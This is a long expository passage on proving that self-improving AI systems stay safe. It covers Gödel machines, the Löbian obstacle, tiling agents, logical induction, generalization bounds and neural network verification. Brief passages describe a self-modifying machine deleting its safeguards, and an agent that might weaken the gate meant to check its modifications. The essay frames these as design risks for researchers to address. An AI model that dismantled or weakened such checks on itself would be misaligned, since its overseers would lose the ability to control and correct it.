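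Some of these proofs could be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible fraction of the machine's life, the machine may be able to prove that it is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either choice. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. Yudkowsky described the same protection in his example of not wanting to take the pill.

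One proof covers all later changes because the utility function counts rewards to the end of the machine's life. Suppose *switchprog* would run well for a year and then rewrite itself into something useless. The rewards lost after that year would lower the left side of the inequality, possibly enough to make the target theorem false. Having to account for the new program's later rewrites makes the proof much harder to find. If the new program will also rely on proofs, the old one may need to establish that those proofs are trustworthy, and Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

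### What the optimality theorem leaves open

Schmidhuber proved that every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", assuming that the axioms don't contradict one another. If the machine doesn't switch, its current code goes on searching and might find a better replacement later, so the right side of the inequality already includes the value of waiting. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

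"Globally optimal" here means better than continuing to search with the current searcher. The new program need not be the best possible, or even good by human standards. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can still describe the real machine and its surroundings incorrectly.

The machine also ignores every improvement that it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will also miss many provable ones. Engineers often install useful changes after trials that fall well short of proof, so Schmidhuber's reply that humans can't do much either if no proof exists seems hasty. A Gödel machine could use trial results too, but only if its axioms allow it to turn them into a proof about expected reward.

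We also can't tell from the optimality theorem when the first useful proof will turn up. By a separate theorem, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of the steps that a given proof technique would take, but that constant can be enormous. The searcher gives longer techniques less time, so if there are ten possible instructions, a technique of 50 instructions gets about 1/10⁵⁰ of the time. At a billion steps a second, even a technique that finished in a single step might have to wait 10⁴¹ seconds for its turn, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Schmidhuber pointed out that the machine can rewrite its searcher to remove such delays, but it must first use the slow searcher to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. He left open which theorems designers should supply at the start to make the search practical.

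Even a proved change can turn out badly, because the proof is about an average. The environment axioms may describe a set of probability distributions, in which case the machine proves statements about expected reward under them. Suppose it controls the reservoir and considers keeping the water higher. In a normal year this earns an extra 10 million dollars, but the axioms imply a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a flood that costs a billion. The expected gain is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9 million dollars a year. The machine can prove that the change is an improvement, so it will make the change. As with the spillway, the chance of a flood over fifty years is almost 5%, and a flood would not show that the proof was wrong.

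So the utility function can still let risk accumulate, which the proofs were meant to prevent. If each approved change carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster over a million changes is only 37%. The machine considers how bad a disaster would be, but it accepts the risk whenever the expected gain is large enough. Schmidhuber's framework also allows designers to have the machine maximise the worst outcome instead. That would make it more cautious, but if the axioms allow a catastrophe whatever the machine does, the safer program's worst outcome may be as bad as the riskier one's, and the machine would then have no reason to prefer the safer program.

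The probabilities also come from the axioms. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that must find hidden fuel depots in a partly unknown environment. Its axioms assume that the environment is unlikely to react in ways that are hard to compute. This assumption lets the robot make near-optimal predictions, but its designers would have trouble confirming it. Schmidhuber also noted that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with a certain probability.

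The requirement for proof may not be permanent. Schmidhuber observed that in some environments the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, and that the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The design allows this because it protects expected utility. For a safeguard to survive every rewrite, either the utility function must make it worth keeping or the target theorem must explicitly require it.

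### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation and described its state in MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built a programming system called Sleight that let running programs inspect and change their own code, their variables and the record of which functions were currently running. A program could damage itself but could not crash the underlying system. Sleight divided computation into tiny blocks, and a program could examine itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave it about 50 million opportunities a second.

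Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but he had not finished describing the system's rules of operation inside a program that the system runs. The machine needs this description before it can prove anything about itself. He also said that Löb's theorem might cause problems, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They generally rely on the assumption that what they reason about doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a running program that contains the prover. Steunebrink doubted that anyone would simply program such a machine, start it and wait for success. He expected AI systems, like children, to need a lot of testing and correction as they grew, and he was working on a second project based on that idea.

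Practical systems mostly no longer require proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, found that developers had replaced them with statistical approximations. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates its changes by benchmark scores rather than proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, explain that proofs of improvement are hard to obtain for learning systems because people evaluate them through noisy observations.

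Finding proofs is easier than it was in 2013, now that AI systems can write computer-checked proofs of new results, but the axioms are still a problem. To prove that a retrained forecaster will do better next year, the reservoir's engineers would need an axiom relating next year's weather to the past thirty years of records, and a better theorem prover would not make that axiom more likely to be true.

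## Proving that a more capable successor can be trusted

Even if the reservoir's engineers had a correct axiom about next year's weather and every other axiom they needed, a system that makes only proved changes would have trouble replacing the part of itself that finds proofs and acts on them. The replacement will make its own decisions, and if it is better at this than the old version, the old version can't predict them.

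IBM's programmers faced a mild form of the problem when their chess program, Deep Blue, played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. This gave them what *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes as a well-justified but abstract belief that the program was "trying to win". Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that an observer can become surer of how a game will end while becoming less sure of the next move.

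Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is this kind of reasoning applied to one's own successor. The old version proves that, for every forecast, whatever the successor does is safe, without proving individual predictions such as "at a forecast of 96 metres the successor will open the spillway".

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, argues that expected utility maximisation, the usual mathematics of rational choice, doesn't fit an agent reasoning about a more capable successor. To calculate an action's value, an ideal maximiser works backwards from the last decision it will face, so it must already know what it would choose in every future situation. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought it unlikely that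 real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let *T* be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose an agent takes an action *a* only if it has a proof in *T* of the sentence Safe(*a*), and otherwise does nothing, which we assume is safe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a design of this kind, in which an intelligent but untrusted component suggests actions with proofs attached, and "safe" means having an expected utility at least as high as that of the default action.

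People can trust this agent without predicting what it will do. It takes only the default action or actions that *T* proves safe, so if the theorems of *T* are true, everything it does is safe.

Now the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*, but is much better at finding proofs. It would like to reuse the argument:

1. Whatever the successor does will be the default action or some action *b* for which *T* proves Safe(*b*).
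2. If *T* proves Safe(*b*), then *b* is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can prove line 1 in *T* by examining the successor's code, but it cannot prove line 2 if *T* is consistent. If *T* proves that some disastrous action *d*, such as keeping the spillway shut during a flood, is not safe, then line 2 implies that *T* does not also prove Safe(*d*), so *T* is consistent. Proving line 2 in *T* would therefore let *T* prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind.

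In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result, now called Löb's theorem. If *T* proves □φ → φ, where □φ is the sentence "*T* proves φ", then *T* proves φ. This follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and let *T* + ¬φ be *T* with "φ is false" as an extra axiom. This larger theory proves that φ is false, so it also proves that □φ is false, which means that *T* does not prove φ. It can then prove that adding ¬φ to *T* produces no contradiction, because any contradiction would give a proof of φ in *T*. So *T* + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so *T* + ¬φ is inconsistent, which means that *T* proves φ.

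The agent can therefore prove line 2 only for actions that *T* already proves safe. It would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, which means doing in advance the thinking it wanted a successor to do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. A design tiles if each version of the agent has reason to keep that design in the next version, like a tile repeated across a floor.

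Adding line 2 to the axioms makes the problem worse. Logicians can construct a theory with the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true", but by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement the axiom covers, including Safe(*d*), whether or not *d* is safe.

The obstacle can arise even if *T* is sound. It applies to a single successor whose code the agent knows completely, whereas Rice's theorem concerns procedures that have to judge arbitrary programs. The successor can even be an exact copy of the agent, or the agent's own program still running tomorrow. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

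### A three-generation descent

A stronger theory can prove that whatever a weaker theory proves is true, though a theory can't prove this about itself. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₁ proves is true.

The first generation of the agent uses *T*₂. It designs a second generation that acts on proofs in *T*₁, and it can complete the three-line argument because *T*₂ includes the axiom that theorems of *T*₁ are true. The second generation can build a third that uses *T*₀, for the same reason. The third generation can still take ordinary actions that it proves safe one at a time, but it cannot approve a fourth generation that acts on proofs in *T*₀, because *T*₀ has no axiom that a theory's theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with *T*₇ and can rewrite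 itself only seven times.

This limit is less serious than it sounds. Engineers can define the billionth theory in the sequence about as briefly as the seventh, and starting from it would allow for all the changes in Yudkowsky's calculation. A successor with a weaker theory can also be a more capable machine, since it might have faster hardware and a far better method of finding proofs. But the engineers would have to set the number of generations in advance, and two machines using the same theory could not rely on each other's conclusions. Starting from an infinite level does not remove the limit, because an agent whose theory lets it trust every numbered theory must still pick one of them for its first successor, and that number limits how many generations can follow.

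### Trusting a successor without putting off the work

Any way of avoiding the descent must also avoid what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

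The reasoning depends on line 2, because today's agent relies on tomorrow's proof being right. An agent using ZFC can't prove line 2, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle is useful here because it prevents the delay. The agent needs to trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that every generation leaves the work to the next.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways for a chain of trusted successors to continue without end. One is Herreshoff's "waterfall", an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next one's theorems are true. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a MIRI workshop's summary of open problems (not the report of the same name), agents built this way procrastinate.

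Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that avoids the problem by limiting what each can prove about the next. Every theory in it proves only true statements, and each proves that the next is right about sentences of the form "for every *n*, such-and-such holds", provided that a computer could check each case. An example is "for every *n*, the AI has not destroyed the world by time *n*", if the environment is computable. "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, so an agent cannot rely on a successor's proof of it. Fallenstein and Soares showed that comparisons of expected reward can be put in the required form if later rewards count for less, because this limits how much the distant future can add. The agent can rewrite itself indefinitely, but each version must use a different theory from the last.

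The other approach in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified number of steps. Its special axiom is that if κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a sentence about κ, then the sentence is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Löb's theorem does not apply because the axiom implies a different sentence from the one proved.

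An agent using this theory takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to no disaster within κ steps. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than zero, the successor will have proved its own action safe for κ steps, so by the axiom that action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If building the successor takes one harmless step, this makes κ safe steps in total. The agent cannot justify putting off the button, because it must press it within κ steps and κ might be zero. People looking at the design from outside can see that the argument works for any number and conclude that disaster never comes. The agent can't reach that conclusion by the same argument, because its theory does not prove that κ is greater than zero.

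The missing step causes a practical problem. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of an agent that faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself work through the same decision and choose an action. Copying the choice would save a lot of computing, but the agent trusts its copy only about later decisions, not the one it faces now. A reader objected that agents perhaps shouldn't imitate like this. If a reliable source told an agent that it was about to take some action, the agent could infer that the action must be safe and take it, whatever it was. The summary's author replied that the copy must also have reached its decision independently.

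An agent can have similar trouble trusting its past self. Suppose it proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook because its memory is full, and reads it a week later. It knows it must have proved the theorem, but under most of these designs it can't conclude that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on "I proved φ" just as it would on φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem but not the original one. Agents with the waterfall designs can trust a slightly altered successor but not themselves, so they would want to rewrite themselves every time they examined their own code.

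### Using probabilities in place of proofs

A reasoner that is 99% confident in its own conclusions might seem to avoid all this. Paul Christiano and colleagues took up the idea in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They wanted a way of assigning probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, so that the assignment describes itself correctly. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

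if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

They proved that a coherent assignment of this kind exists, which is possible because the inequalities are strict. Consider a sentence *G* equivalent to "P(*G*) < ½". If P(*G*) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore of *G*, so P(*G*) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(*G*) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain that *G* was false, so P(*G*) would be 0, also a contradiction. But P(*G*) can be exactly ½. The reasoner then knows its probability for *G* to within any margin of error, however small, but remains unsure whether the value is slightly below ½.

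The principle is about knowing one's own probabilities, which may still be poor. The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but gives no practical way to compute one. Fallenstein and Soares note that agents relying on this system can procrastinate in almost the same way as those that use proofs.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes for longer. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

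A logical inductor therefore learns not to expect its probabilities to drift in a predictable direction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this alone isn't trust. A reasoner could give a statement a probability of 50% while expecting to become certain of it if it is false, and certain of its negation if it is true. On average, it would still expect its future probability to be 50%, but it would also expect to end up wrong.

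The self-trust theorem excludes this kind of expectation in the long run. Take a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that a computer can generate efficiently, and for each day *n* some later day. Let *I*ₙ be 0 if the inductor's probability for φₙ on the later day is at most *p*, and rise smoothly to 1 as that probability goes slightly above *p*. The smooth rise gives the inductor only limited precision about its future beliefs, which avoids trouble from sentences like *G*. Counting φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false, and writing Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day *n*, the theorem gives:

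Eₙ(φₙ · *I*ₙ) ≥ *p* · Eₙ(*I*ₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Suppose *p* is 90% and the inductor expects *I*ₙ to be 0.2, which roughly means a 20% chance that it will later be more than 90% confident. Then, apart from the error, it must give at least an 18% chance to becoming that confident and being right.

The self-trust theorem requires only that the error shrink to zero in the limit, so the error could be as large as possible for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and zero from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. Someone could replace its beliefs for the first million days with nonsense, and the self-trust theorem would still hold. So if an agent has to decide on day 1,000 whether to install a successor, the theorem places no limit on how wrong its trust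 might be on that day. People in the valley could act on a 5% chance of a flood in fifty years, but a guarantee in the limit gives them no figure for any year. The researchers called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theorem is also about one algorithm's beliefs at a later date, not about a successor that runs a different algorithm.

### Tiling results since 2025

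In March 2025 Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he had not shown that such agents would keep their designs.

Their easiest result is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy specifies what to do in every situation. If rewards depend only on the agent's behaviour and not on its code, it gains nothing by changing its code that it couldn't gain by choosing a different policy. But because this agent makes every decision in advance, it never has to trust a later one.

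A more interesting theorem shows that, under several assumptions, an agent making one choice at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each self-modification can fix only one later action and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also value "whatever I turn out to judge best" at least as highly as the best particular action available. Demski and his co-authors admit that this last assumption is demanding, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

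The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if the agent gets the value of its future choices slightly wrong. The error carries over into the conclusion without growing, so an agent that undervalues those choices by at most 0.03 might prefer a self-modification by up to 0.03. To remove that temptation, the agent would have to learn to reduce the error to zero uniformly across all the self-modifications it could make. But Demski and his co-authors observe that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

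These theorems are about an agent with no reason to change, so they don't address whether an agent can approve a better successor. In the 2025 model, a self-modification can set in advance what the agent will do in some situation, but it can't install a faster or cleverer way of deciding. The researchers hope to prove more realistic theorems using logical induction, but their decision rule relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An earlier attempt to combine the rule with logical induction did not produce a tiling theorem.

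Designers could also leave part of the system fixed. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Demski's research programme, suggested assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and letting everything below it become very capable. The commenter thought this might make useful properties easier to establish, though the Löbian obstacle could still matter for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence.

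*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a program that runs on an interpreter, which runs on another interpreter, and so on up a tower. The program can change the rules by which the interpreter one level up runs it, but a gate accepts the change only with a machine-checked proof that everything the original rules could compute still comes out the same. For example, the original rules give no meaning to the expression (2 3 4), which tries to use the number 2 as an operation. A program may define it as multiplication, giving 24, because existing results stay the same, such as (+ 1 2) giving 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the gate's policy, but that change has to pass through the gate one level up.

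The small program that checks the proofs stays fixed, and the people who installed it have already assumed that the proofs it accepts can be trusted, so no version of the system has to prove this about its own proofs. But the system can't replace the checker with a better one, and a proof that old computations still work does not show that the new ones are a good idea.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

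The obvious objection is that nobody builds AI systems that act only on formal proofs, and that self-editing agents instead use benchmarks, which Löb's theorem does not limit. Some doubted early on that the subject deserved much attention. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant named Jacob disputed that AI researchers widely acknowledged this kind of self-reasoning as an important problem.

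Fallenstein and Soares considered formal logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expected self-improving systems to use it whenever they needed very high confidence in some property of a later version. They also expected reasoners that don't use proofs to meet similar difficulties. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defended idealised models by comparison with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of a full search, programmers would have had trouble explaining why any practical shortcut should work.

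The evidence partly supports them. The procrastination paradox also arises in the system of Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities, and the argument behind it requires only that an agent trust its successor enough. The Löbian obstacle does not carry over to probabilities in the same form. The 2025 theorems instead require knowing the value of choices not yet made, which is a problem for any agent that can't think everything through beforehand. The comparison with chess overstates the results so far. Shannon's tree led to working programs, whereas Demski and his co-authors write that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they provide significant practical guidance.

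For today's AI systems, the argument fails a line earlier, at line 1, which says that the successor acts only on proofs. The toy agent could prove this by examining its successor's code. If the successor is a neural network, its code mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers that came from training, and reading it doesn't reveal any rule by which the network decides.

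## What can be proved about a component that learns

Designers use components they can't read because no exact method is known or the known one is too slow. The reservoir's engineers trained their forecaster for the first reason. The second applies to power grids, whose operators must keep deciding how much each generator should produce without overloading any line. Solvers can calculate this from the physics of alternating current, but they are slow on large grids, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of this sort, along with others that recommend which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision.

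Some theorems about learning components use a sample of a component's past performance to bound how often it will fail. Others use a trained network's weights to show that it behaves properly on every input in some range.

### Bounding a failure rate from a sample

Suppose the reservoir's engineers count a forecast as a failure if it is more than half a metre too low. They test one fixed forecaster on *n* cases that played no part in its training, and it fails on a fraction *r̂* of them. Its true failure rate, *r*, is the chance that it fails on a new case from the same source. If the cases are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test was misleading:

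P(*r* > *r̂* + ε) ≤ exp(−2*n*ε²).

If the engineers will accept a chance δ that the forecaster's true failure rate exceeds its observed rate by more than ε, they need to test it on *n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) cases. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 6.908 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 cases. If the forecaster fails on 2% of them, the engineers can be 99.9% confident that its true failure rate is at most 3%.

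The inequality applies to any forecaster, however opaque, because it uses only a count of failures. At one forecast an hour, 34,500 cases take about four years to collect. But forecasts from the same storm tend to fail together, so they aren't independent. If the engineers used only one case a week to keep the cases roughly independent, they would need about 660 years.

The bound also applies to the average failure rate. If heavy rain falls on melting snow in one week out of 500, a forecaster that fails in all of those weeks and no others has a failure rate of 0.2%.

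Showing that the failure rate is much lower takes far more data. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To show with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the engineers would need about 6.9 billion trials without a failure. At one trial an hour, this would take nearly 800,000 years. A simulator could supply billions of cases in less time, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulated rivers.

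### Choosing among many models

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a forecaster that the engineers chose before looking at the sample. Training uses the sample to choose the forecaster, and with enough candidates, one will do well by luck. To allow for *N* candidates, the engineers can add up the *N* chances of being misled, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(*N*/δ). For a million candidates, the number of cases needed rises from 34,500 to about 103,600.

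In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a general definition of successful learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Let *H* be a family of models, let *R*(*h*) be the true error rate of a model *h*, and let *ĥ* be the model that the learning method picks. The family is PAC learnable if some method achieves the following for every ε and δ above zero, given enough independent samples, and the number that is enough doesn't depend on the source of the samples:

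P(*R*(*ĥ*) ≤ min *R*(*h*) + ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the minimum is over all *h* in *H*. The method is "approximately correct" because it comes within ε of the best model in the family, and "probably" so because it has a chance δ of failing. The best model in the family may still be bad. If no model in the family can represent melting snow, more data won't help.

Many families contain infinitely many models, so counting models can't measure their capacity. For models that answer yes or no, a better measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. The family of rules that answer yes when rainfall exceeds some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can answer yes for the drier of two days and no for the wetter. A family is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite,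 and the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

For large networks these bounds become useless. A one-gigabyte model file contains 8 billion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 billion possible files, and the calculation for *N* candidates then asks for about 28 trillion samples. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got useful bounds for language models by counting only what training had changed. They started from an existing model, trained it further on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and measured the length of the change in bits, *C*. If they sample many answers to each of *m* training problems, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured accuracy minus roughly

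√((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*).

With 10,000 problems and δ = 0.001, a change of a million bits gives a penalty of 5.9, which is too large to guarantee anything because accuracy can't exceed 1. A change of 100 bits gives a penalty of about 0.066. To keep the change short, Zhu and colleagues trained a "teacher" model without this restriction, then trained a second model to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers. The second model kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its guaranteed accuracy came within 6–11% of its measured accuracy.

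The guarantee applies to the compressed model, not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly notes that an earlier bound for the language model Llama 2 covered a version with each parameter rounded to 2 bits and might not hold for the original.

### When new cases differ from the sample

All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample. A change in the source, called distribution shift, is hard to correct for without new data, even when the shift looks mild. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem that a learner can, with high probability, end up wrong more than half the time, even when the right answer for each input stays the same and the learner's models can barely distinguish the old mix of inputs from the new one. A bound like Hoeffding's works again if the engineers can collect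 a fresh sample from the new source, with the right answers, and nobody uses that sample to choose the model. They may not have time to collect it before the dangerous storm comes.

A system can also cause the shift by acting on its own predictions. Suppose the forecaster correctly predicts that the water will reach 97 metres if the spillway stays closed. The controller opens the spillway and the water peaks at 94. The records now show heavy rain followed by a level of 94. If the engineers retrain the forecaster on these records without the spillway commands, it will learn to predict 94 after heavy rain. The controller will then keep the spillway closed, and the water will reach 97. The new forecaster may fit the records perfectly, and a PAC bound calculated from them may be correct for the conditions in which the engineers collected that data.

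Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the field to a 2020 framework by Perdomo and colleagues, in which the chosen model influences the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then changes the data distribution. A system that retrains itself goes through this cycle without anyone deciding to start it.

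Some guarantees can still be proved when a model's predictions affect what it is predicting. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) derives error bounds for cases where the sample, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks good in tests and fails in use. Predictions can also be correct on average without being useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions which influence events can match the frequencies of the outcomes exactly and still explain none of the variation. Similarly, if it rains on a random tenth of days, a daily forecast of a 10% chance of rain matches the overall frequency but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

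### Keeping the family of models limited

Self-modification can also break the assumption that the model comes from a limited family. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) considered agents that can change their learning algorithm, their family of models, their architecture, the kind of computer they run on, or their rule for approving changes. They proved that PAC learnability survives self-modification if and only if the family of all models an agent could reach under its own self-modification policy has a finite VC dimension. If it does, the usual bounds apply to the whole family at once. Otherwise, a classical result shows that no sample size is large enough for every possible source of data.

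Their example is an agent that answers yes wherever a polynomial is positive, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever doing so improves its score on the available data. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any pattern of yes and no on *d* + 1 points. With 1,000 records, the agent can therefore reach a perfect fit by degree 999, even if the answers were assigned by coin toss. Each increase in degree improves the score, but the final fit gives no reason to expect the next answer to be right. Changing only the agent's learning speed would not enlarge the family of polynomials it can use.

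A limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the models the agent can reach, taken together, and not just to each version of the agent separately. A family with a single model in it has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that moves freely between such families can reach any model.

Wang and colleagues proposed a gate that enforces such a limit, which they call the Two-Gate rule. The designers first fix a family *G* with capacity at most *K*. They then calculate a margin ε such that, with high probability, the measured error of every model in *G* on a set of validation data is within ε of its true error. They must do this before looking at the validation data. The gate accepts a modification only if it passes two tests:

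- Every model in the modified system's family belongs to *G*.
- The measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest true improvement worth having.

The drop has to include 2ε because the old model's measured error may be too high by ε and the new one's too low by ε. Writing *R̂* for measured error,

*R*(new) ≤ *R̂*(new) + ε ≤ *R̂*(old) − ε − τ ≤ *R*(old) − τ.

So every accepted modification lowers the true error by at least τ. The designers can reuse the same validation data for any number of modifications because the margin holds for all of *G* at once. If τ is one percentage point and the error starts at 10%, the gate can accept at most ten modifications.

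This protection can also make the gate reject real improvements. Suppose *G* contains a million forecasters and the engineers have 100,000 independent validation cases. At 99.9% confidence, ε is about 0.0103, so a replacement must lower the measured failure rate by more than two percentage points. If the current forecaster fails on 2% of the cases, the gate would reject even a perfect replacement.

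The rule also doesn't protect against distribution shift, since Wang and colleagues assume that all the data come from one fixed source. And it works only while the gate stays in place. An agent might score better by weakening the gate, so they require that the gate either can't be changed or can change only in ways that preserve the same limit. Ordinary code can compare two error rates and check a limit, so engineers could put the gate in the verified core and use a design proof to show that the system never installs a modification that fails either test.

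Any computer with a fixed amount of memory meets the theorem's condition, because it can hold only finitely many different models and its reachable family therefore has a finite VC dimension. But as the one-gigabyte file shows, a finite capacity can still be far too large for the data, so designers have to keep *K* small relative to their sample. A system that exceeds this limit loses the guarantee, but not necessarily its accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often do much better on new cases than worst-case bounds predict.

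### Proving properties of a trained network

Once training has finished, a neural network is a fixed, very long formula. Neural network verification means proving that the formula's output meets some condition for every input in a given range. The proof doesn't rely on a sample of inputs or on assumptions about which inputs are likely.

The most common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Suppose a network classifies an image *x*\* as a stop sign, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any pixel. The property is then:

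for every image *x*, if |*x*ᵢ − *x*\*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, then the network scores "stop sign" at least as high as any other answer.

This holds even against an attacker who chooses the worst changes within the limit. But it covers only the network's behavior near one image, and the network could label that image and every nearby variation a stop sign when the image shows something else.

A small example shows how verifiers find such proofs. Suppose a forecaster has one input, the day's rainfall *x* in centimetres, and two neurons, *a* and *b*. Each neuron does a simple sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

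*a* = max(0, *x* − 1)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 3)

forecast = 93.5 + 2*a* − *b*

The engineers want to prove that for every rainfall from 2 to 4 centimetres, the forecast is above 95 metres and the spillway therefore opens. Bound propagation passes the whole range through the network at once. If *x* is between 2 and 4, then *a* is between 1 and 3, and *b* is between 0 and 1. The forecast is lowest when *a* is small and *b* is large, so it is at least 93.5 + 2 − 1 = 94.5.

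That isn't high enough, but the bound is lower than it needs to be because it combines *a* = 1, which happens at 2 centimetres of rain, with *b* = 1, which happens at 4. The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at 3 centimetres. From 2 to 3, *a* is at least 1 and *b* is zero, so the forecast is at least 95.5. From 3 to 4, *a* is at least 2 and *b* is at most 1, so the forecast is at least 96.5. Together these two cases prove the property.

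With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, splitting can settle any question of this kind about a network built from such neurons. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons, could require up to 2³⁰⁰. The leading verifiers calculate tighter bounds to reduce the number of splits and process many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

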